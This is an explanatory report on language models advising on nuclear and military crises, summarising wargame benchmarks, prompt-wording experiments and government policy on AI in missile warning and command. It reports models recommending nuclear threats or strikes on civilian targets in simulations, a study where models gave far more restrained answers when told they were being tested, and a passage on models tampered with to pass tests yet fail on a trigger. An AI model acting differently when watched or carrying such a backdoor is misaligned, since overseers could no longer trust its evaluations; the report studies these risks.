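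The answers also depended on which country the model was advising. Averaged across models, the nuclear share was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, since nuclear doctrines differ and some states threaten early nuclear use as a matter of policy. They did not put the same questions to human experts, so there is no human baseline for judging whether 8% or 23% is high.

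### Five runs of the same prompt

The models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of escalation prompts, with rates ranging from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 24% of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers shuffled the order of the options each time, which may explain a little of the disagreement between runs.

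Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20% of runs on a particular question. If five officers each ask it once, there is a 67% chance that at least one of them gets that advice, and an officer who does cannot tell from that answer what the others were told. Someone who already favours a threat can also keep asking until the model agrees.

A model can be consistent without being cautious. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, and it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers. DeepSeek had one of the highest rates of nuclear answers, but 78% of them came from prompts to which it also gave non-nuclear answers. A commander could learn something from seeing that split, which would not be visible in a single answer.

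Lowering a model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks each word, can make its answers more alike. The benchmark used a fairly high temperature of 1. A lower one would probably have raised the 43%, but it would not have improved the answers, and it would have hidden how close a model had come to recommending something else.

### How much a sentence can do

Jensen and colleagues also added a pair of sentences to some escalation prompts. One stated that the country's survival was in danger, and the other raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The share of nuclear answers rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. When the second sentence mentioned a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek's share rose significantly, by 5.4 points. The two sentences always appeared together,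 so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

Wording can reduce a model's tendency to escalate as well as increase it. Elbaum and Panter reran a version of Rivera's game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and measured how far different settings and instructions reduced its average escalation score.

| Change | Reduction in escalation score |
|---|---|
| A 50-word summary of research on escalation | 8% |
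| An instruction to plan how to balance goals and risks | 28% |
| Temperature lowered from 1 to 0.5 | 38% |
| Temperature lowered from 1 to 0.01 | 48% |
| An instruction to think through ways to de-escalate | 57% |

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that a careful user can easily change a model's advice, although they tested only one model, with ten runs per condition. But the same results imply that a careless or frightened user can do so just as easily. The study also did not measure whether the calmer nations achieved their goals, so an adviser that always recommended restraint would score very well even though it might fail a country under attack.

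Models may also answer differently when told that they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100, given forecasts of success, public support, casualties and cost. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" to the start of half the prompts cut the average rating from 21 to 7, and the rating fell for all 20 models.

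The extra sentence also changed what the ratings depended on. The probability of success had the largest effect for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian casualties had the largest effect for 12 of the 20 with it. This happened mainly because the probability of success and public support had less effect on the ratings, and the weight on civilian casualties did not clearly increase overall.

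Chupilkin does not treat the result as evidence of deception. The sentence mentions human values, so a model may respond to it as a hint about which answer the user wants. Even so, a model that gives restrained advice in an official evaluation may give harsher advice once deployed, when nothing in the prompt suggests a test.

Some instructions change a model's advice despite having no obvious connection with war or values. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 advise a fictional country that was already winning and could destroy its rival without any risk of retaliation. The model recommended a launch in 40% of runs. Telling it to write out all its analysis in English raised this to 93%, while the same instruction with "Japanese" in place of "English" produced 37%. Each figure comes from only 30 runs, but the gap between 93% and 37% is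 far too large to be chance. GPT-5.2 and three other models recommended a launch in at least 83% of runs, whatever the scenario or language.

### Do games invite dramatic play?

Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when simply asked whether to launch a nuclear strike. A game can therefore draw out recommendations that an official who asked directly would not receive. The prompt also told the model that its leaders expected it to win, and did not mention civilians.

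Payne's prompts also set up a drama, describing one leader as unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures and the other as anxious not to look weak. A model that played these roles well would escalate, regardless of what it might recommend elsewhere. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style in both roles. The character descriptions are therefore unlikely to explain the differences between models, but they could still have made all three more aggressive.

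Other designs have produced much calmer results. Payne found in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) that models took more risks when a choice was framed as avoiding losses, but that they almost never picked the most aggressive option in geopolitical scenarios. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, describes a simulated border crisis between two nuclear powers. The simulation's designers had expected escalation because of Rivera's and Payne's work, but the players set their own agendas and avoided war, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons.

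Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that games between models provide data about models, not about how people behave in a crisis. This is a good reason not to replace human players, but it does not weaken the games as evidence about what a model might advise. They also suggest that the models escalate because of what their training data leaves out. Published work on nuclear strategy concentrates on threats and resolve, and governments overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Officials express their doubts in private, so those doubts do not enter the training data. This explanation is plausible, but outsiders cannot test it without access to that data.

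### From choosing an action to summarising a file

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, language models chose what military action to take in 90 simulated conflicts. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90, so an armed force's choice of model may affect how often it is advised to strike civilian targets.

These rates do not apply directly to a model that only summarises reports, because it does not choose between a blockade and a missile strike. Whether a model threatens nuclear war in a game may not predict whether it will summarise a file faithfully or omit the most important qualification.

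Instability is more likely to carry over to summaries, because a model writes them by the same partly random process. Given the invented file on the missile depot, it might include the mechanic's phone call in one run and omit it in the next, and a reader who sees only one version would not know that they differ. Summaries may vary less than responses to the escalation scenarios, though, because the model has a source to follow. In the benchmark's scenarios about whether a country should seek nuclear weapons, where models nearly always recommended against it, all five runs agreed on 99% of prompts. Runs probably disagree most often when a file is ambiguous, which is when a commander most needs help.

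Sensitivity to wording could also affect summaries. An officer who asks a model to "summarise the threats in this file" may get a more alarming document than one who asks it to "summarise this file". Chupilkin's result is the most relevant here, because one sentence changed which facts had the most influence on the answer, and facts with little influence are the most likely to be left out of a summary. Since the country's name also had an effect, a model might describe the same troop movement in stronger terms when the troops are North Korean.

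All this is inference, since none of these experiments tested summaries written by a model. An agency could check it with a small experiment in which a model summarises the same file 20 times under each of several instructions, and count how often each important fact appears. The test should include a change of country. It should also include a sentence about national survival, because a frightened officer might well type one.

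Officers can also easily go from using a model for summaries to using it for advice. After reading a summary, an officer can ask the same model what to do next, and the answer will then depend on how the model chooses actions.

A summary can influence a decision even if nobody asks for advice. In Payne's first-strike scenario, the players read that their opponent was preparing a massive nuclear attack. In one game, Claude opened by returning its forces to their starting positions. The first reason it gave was that another line in the briefing rated confidence in the intelligence as "moderate with significant gaps". A summary of the briefing could easily have left out that line.

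## Where nuclear-armed states let AI into warning and command

At least five of the nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, China, France, Britain and India) have said that humans will keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. None of their statements rules out AI in the systems that detect missiles, assess warnings and summarize intelligence for the people who make that decision.

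### What governments have promised

The United States made its promise first. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a podcast interview, the former official Chris McGuire recalls proposing it at the White House in mid-2021, after a national commission on AI had recommended restrictions. He says defence officials found the idea odd, and that it entered the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the main statement of US nuclear policy, almost because they had bigger things to argue about.

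The table lists that promise and the main ones since. The later entries come from the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026), and The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

| Date | Who | What humans should control |
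|---|---|---|
| 2022 | United States | "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on nuclear use |
| 2022 | France and Britain | All actions critical to "informing and executing sovereign decisions" |
| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| December 2025 | UN General Assembly | Nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI |
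| October 2026 | India | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| December 2026 | The 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons | All nuclear weapons, with a warning about AI in early-warning systems |

The Chinese and Indian commitments cover only the final decision. The American, British and French ones go further, because "informing" a decision plausibly includes missile warning. But they require a human in the loop and do not exclude AI. For example, software might classify an object as a missile, and a duty officer with no other evidence might then report high confidence in an attack. The government would have kept its commitment because a human took the action that informed the president, even though the officer added nothing to the software's classification.

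McGuire would not want a stricter promise. He calls "no AI in NC3" (nuclear command, control and communications) a "profoundly wrong" reading of the policy and expects AI to be very useful in early warning. In the same interview, Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House, says he sees the Biden–Xi statement as evidence that the two countries share an intent, though he would not call it an agreement.

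The annual defence act that Congress passed in December 2024 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. This policy again covers the order to launch but not the warning that leads to it.

The United States has also withdrawn a public rule on keeping humans involved in nuclear decisions. A framework that the Biden administration issued in October 2024, alongside its National Security Memorandum 25, barred agencies from using AI to remove the human from actions critical to informing or executing a president's nuclear decisions. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded that memorandum "and associated guidance". The new text doesn't mention nuclear weapons, but it ordered a classified annex and a new policy on AI in national security systems,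 either of which could contain an equivalent rule. It also requires testing and evaluation of AI systems, which is one reason Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, considers it more cautious than the same administration's earlier directives.

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, leaves a similar gap. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, points out that the directive covers weapons that select or attack targets but not software that analyses intelligence or recommends actions. The June memorandum ordered an update within 90 days. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, diplomats also concentrated on autonomous weapons until about 2023 and have since paid more attention to other military uses of AI.

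The UN resolution of December 2025 covers the whole nuclear command system. It warns of "shortened action and response windows" and calls on nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put human control into practice. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six of the votes against came from nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. Three of those six had already promised human control, and the resolution quotes their promises.

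Their reasons for opposing it are not entirely clear. The American delegation complained of a "global governance regime" for AI, but Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that it was explaining its vote on a broader resolution about military AI. All nine nuclear-armed states then stayed away from the December 2026 conference where the ban treaty's parties named early-warning systems. So the states that have asked most directly for limits on AI in warning are ones without nuclear weapons.

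### What US Strategic Command has said

Admiral Richard Correll, the commander of US Strategic Command, said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission and helped it interpret "vast data streams". Kimball (2026) quotes this with some alarm in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*.

In August, Correll told an intelligence conference that AI would not replace humans in key decisions, but that it could detect signs of change long before an analyst did, giving more time to warn leaders. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* also reports him saying that the first country to harness AI responsibly for sensing, planning and command would have a "possibly existential advantage", and that the United States was "not where we need to be yet".

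Two months earlier, two outside specialists, Scharre and Depp (2026), described more modest progress in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*. They write that nuclear operations were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although some nuclear work continued, for example on the cybersecurity of command systems. Their account is compatible with Correll's because "AI and machine learning" covers a great deal of ordinary data analysis. His statement is therefore not evidence that a neural network assesses missile warnings, let alone a language model.

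There is even less public evidence about other countries. Vaddi calls the use of AI in the American and Chinese militaries a well-kept secret, and any claim that one side is ahead in nuclear warning should be treated as a guess.

### Three projects

In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software to help the US Space Force discard false missile tracks. A track is the path that a warning system assigns to an object from a series of detections. The software uses the object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile, according to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026). No public source confirms that the software has entered service.

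The second project is newer and broader. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, announced plans for software that would combine data from satellites, radars and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss.

The third deals with events before a launch. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes Rhombus Power, a company with a $200 million Air Force contract, whose software predicts what other countries' forces will do. The software reportedly made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 were right. The article warns that such predictions could support "left of launch" operations, which use sabotage, cyberattacks or air strikes to stop a missile before anyone fires it.

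A 78% success rate means very little by itself because it depends mostly on which questions the software answered. It is much easier to predict that a missile brigade will stay in its barracks tomorrow than to predict that it will attack. The company says its software also helped calm a clash between India and Pakistan by identifying activity at Pakistani bases that observers might have mistaken for nuclear preparations. That would be a good example of a benefit, but the company is the only source for the claim.

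### Learning from attacks that never happened

To train a machine-learning classifier for missile warning, engineers show it many signals marked "missile" and many marked "not a missile", and adjust it until it separates them well. Messmer of Chatham House and Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, both point out that there is almost no data from nuclear crises to train it on, and none from a nuclear missile attack.

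How much this matters depends on what the software has to decide.

| Question | Real examples to learn from |
|---|---|
| Is this object a missile? | Many, from test launches and space launches |
| Is this a large attack? | None, only simulations |
| Does the other side intend to attack? | No nuclear cases, and few close parallels |

Northrop's software addresses the first question, for which the data are reasonably good, but the examples come from known missiles. Correll's list of new threats includes hypersonic gliders and weapons that travel through orbit, and countries have tested both much less often than ordinary ballistic missiles.

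Testing is also much easier for false alarms than for missed attacks. To be 95% confident that software gives fewer than one false alarm in 10,000 hours, testers need about 30,000 hours without any. (At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing none in 30,000 hours is about 5%.) That is nearly three and a half years, but testers can replay old sensor recordings in far less time. No such archive exists for attacks, so testers have to rely on simulations. If the software catches all of 300 simulated attacks, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of attacks, but that result applies only to attacks that resemble the simulations.

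A simulation contains only what its designers thought of. Soviet engineers expected the satellites' sideways view to suppress sunlight, so they probably would not have simulated the reflections that caused the 1983 false alarm. Recordings from earlier autumns might have contained those reflections.

An extension of the earlier invented example shows why the difference between the two kinds of test matters. The warning system detects 99% of attacks, and in calm times about 1% of its alarms are real. Engineers add a filter that removes 90% of the false alarms and, in simulations, only 1% of the real ones. This raises the chance that an alarm is real from about 1% to about 9%. But if the filter discards 20% of real alarms when the enemy uses an unfamiliar missile, the system misses about 21% of those attacks, and nobody would know beforehand.

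A filter for false tracks is a fairly safe use of AI, provided that operators can still see what it has removed. A large attack would produce hundreds of tracks, and wrongly removing a fifth of them would not hide it. The filter is more likely to hide a small attack, or the first few missiles of a large one.

### The case for AI in warning

Messmer and Higgins both argue that AI could give leaders more time to decide by speeding up analysis, and both want limits on how governments use it. Agahi adds that AI could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles and detect when a sensor is behaving abnormally. Monitoring sensors is attractive because technical faults have caused several false alarms, but it would not have caught the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, when the sensors were working.

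Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, wants to use AI more ambitiously, to predict how an adversary would respond to an attack. *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (Peters, 2026) gives an example in which the United States is considering a conventional attack on a Chinese naval base. A model of China's leaders estimates a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases, a 20% chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat this as one input among several. Peters opposes giving AI any authority to launch, and accepts that the risks of greatly speeding up nuclear decisions probably outweigh the benefits.

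Peters argues that if AI predicts an enemy's reactions better than people do, it would be irresponsible not to use it. That is hard to dispute, but nobody can find out whether AI does predict them better. Forecasters check a 10% estimate by making many such forecasts and counting how often the event happens. No two nuclear powers have fought a war of the kind Peters describes, so there would be no way to tell whether a model's estimate of 10% should have been 1% or 30%. The KGB's score of Soviet strength had the same defect. An AI model could still be useful for suggesting reactions that planners had overlooked, if it left out the percentages.

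### The case against

Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people judge risk, and Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford, argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026) that existing AI is dangerous enough. They think it could amplify people's blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis.

The main argument for AI is that it condenses information, but the same system can also give leaders too much of it. Software may reduce a million sensor readings to ten tracks, which leaves the analyst with less to read. It may then add a threat assessment, six suspicious connections and four response options, all of which the president has to read.

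Kimball is concerned that faster processing, by allowing faster operations, may weaken human oversight of the war plans as well as of the final decision. Plans that staff wrote months earlier determine which options a president sees, so AI used in planning could shape a nuclear decision even if no one uses it during the crisis.

Others worry about misplaced trust. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* argues that attention to the Biden–Xi statement has overshadowed the risk of false confidence in the information leaders receive. Agahi, citing a 2025 SIPRI study, warns that AI-generated assessments could influence a decision without accounting for uncertainty or political context. Experiments on automation bias support this worry in general, though none tested serving warning crews.

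Higgins suggests using several algorithms trained on different data, so that bad data in one set does not cause errors in all of them. This helps only if the data have different origins. Two programs trained on attack data from the same simulator could share its flaws.

Disagreement between displays exposed the false alerts of 1979 and 1980. Software that merges satellite, radar and intelligence data into a single assessment might resolve such a disagreement before anyone sees it. The Defense Innovation Unit's plan could avoid this by showing each source's reading beside the combined result, but the system would have to be designed that way from the start.

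Deliberate interference could also affect several sources at once. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe attackers who corrupt a model's training data, or tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in tests but fails on a particular trigger. Such a fault is worse than a random one because an enemy can choose when it happens.

### Do the saved minutes reach the president?

The time available to a president who wants to launch under attack is what remains after everything else:

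**decision time = flight time − time to detect, assess and brief − time to carry out the order**

AI that analyses sensor data can shorten only part of the middle term. In Blair's timeline, crews report their confidence three minutes after satellites detect a launch, so even instant analysis would save at most three minutes. The rest of the time before the decision is spent reaching and briefing the president, which better classification of tracks would not speed up.

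Three extra minutes would still be worth having, because they would give the president ten minutes instead of seven, or three in a submarine attack that would otherwise leave none. But the ground radars would not report any earlier, so the president would have only satellite evidence during the extra minutes at the start.

The president might not get those minutes. Staff might fill them with a longer briefing or more options, or commanders might use them to act sooner. There is some sign that commanders would prefer to act sooner. Peters quotes General Anthony Cotton, Correll's predecessor, telling the Senate in 2025 that Strategic Command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making". Cotton added that AI would remain subordinate to human authority, but a person with full authority may still have very little time to decide.

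The Maven system suggests that time saved by AI may not go to deliberation, since commanders seem to have used it mostly to strike more targets. The comparison is imperfect because the Americans set their own deadline in Iran, while a president facing incoming missiles gains nothing by deciding at minute 12 what could wait until minute 17. Within one country's procedures, at least some of the saved time would probably remain for deliberation.

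The other side's reaction is the bigger problem. Higgins fears that states will rush to automate and so shorten everyone's timelines. In an article quoted by The New Republic, John Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, describes one way this could happen. If AI lets one country track another's missile launchers and submarines continuously, the second country may doubt that its forces would survive a first strike. It then has a reason to launch sooner on warning, or to let lower-ranking officers order a launch. The first country would have gained a few minutes of decision time from better analysis, but its rival would have lost more than that. The first country would be less safe too, because a false alarm could lead the rival to launch against it.

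No government has published measurements showing how much of this happens. Strategic Command could measure its own side by running exercises with and without the software, timing how long it takes to get from first detection to the briefing and from the briefing to the order. If the first interval shrank and the second did not grow, the president would have gained no time to decide. The rival's reaction is much harder to measure.

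Correll's kind of early warning, in which AI detects preparations before any launch, could provide hours or days of warning instead of minutes. It also has the weakest evidence, because no radar can confirm or contradict a prediction that another country is preparing to attack. Such a prediction could be very valuable if it prompted a telephone call or a second look, but using it to justify a strike on the missiles before they launch would eliminate the extra time the warning was meant to provide.

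### Which rules would help?

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for turning the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards.

Banning AI from warning systems altogether would be the simplest policy, but it would give up the filtering of false tracks, which is probably AI's best use in this field. It would also be hard to define what the ban covers, because warning systems have relied on automatic processing for decades and machine learning is in many ways an extension of it. Nor could anyone verify a ban, because the satellites that can count silos cannot inspect the software in a command post.

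Keeping one warning channel free of AI looks more practical. Higgins comes close to proposing this, asking that decision-makers always be able to check AI's conclusions against independent sources and that warning systems still work if the AI fails. Crews would see readings from at least one set of sensors processed only by conventional methods. They would need regular practice at interpreting these readings, since people lose skills when software does the work for them.

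The rule would also have to cover disagreements between the channels. It could bar a crew from reporting high confidence in an attack unless the AI-free channel supported it. If each channel independently detects 99% of attacks, requiring both would reduce the share of attacks reported with high confidence to about 98%. The reduction would matter less because under American procedure a medium-confidence report already brings in the president, who would then know that only one channel had detected the attack. The requirement would also make the promise of a human in the loop for "informing" decisions more meaningful, because the human could check the software against the AI-free channel.

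Labelling AI-generated statements is cheaper than maintaining an independent warning channel, and it matters most for written intelligence, where a model's inference can look like a source's report. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose going further by logging how the software reached its output and making a named person accountable for each engagement in which AI helped choose the target. Logs would be more useful to investigators after a mistaken air strike than after a mistaken nuclear launch. A label also competes for attention with the warning itself, as the caution about false alarms did in the Nuclear Biscuit experiment. In missile warning, a label is best used to supplement an independent channel.

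Changing launch policy would do more to prevent a mistaken launch than any rule about software. If a president waits for nuclear explosions before ordering a reply, a classifier's mistake can't cause a launch by itself, and the president no longer has to decide before the missiles land. The usual objections, about deterrence and the president's survival, apply with or without AI.

India told the UN in October 2026 that it was ready to turn its policy of no first use into a formal multilateral commitment. That commitment would restrain a deliberate first strike, but leaders who believe a false alarm think the other side has already struck, so they could launch without believing they had broken it. India's other long-standing proposal, to take weapons off high alert, deals with false alarms more directly. If crews need several hours to make missiles ready, leaders have time to find out that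 a warning came from sunlight, a faulty chip or a misclassified track.
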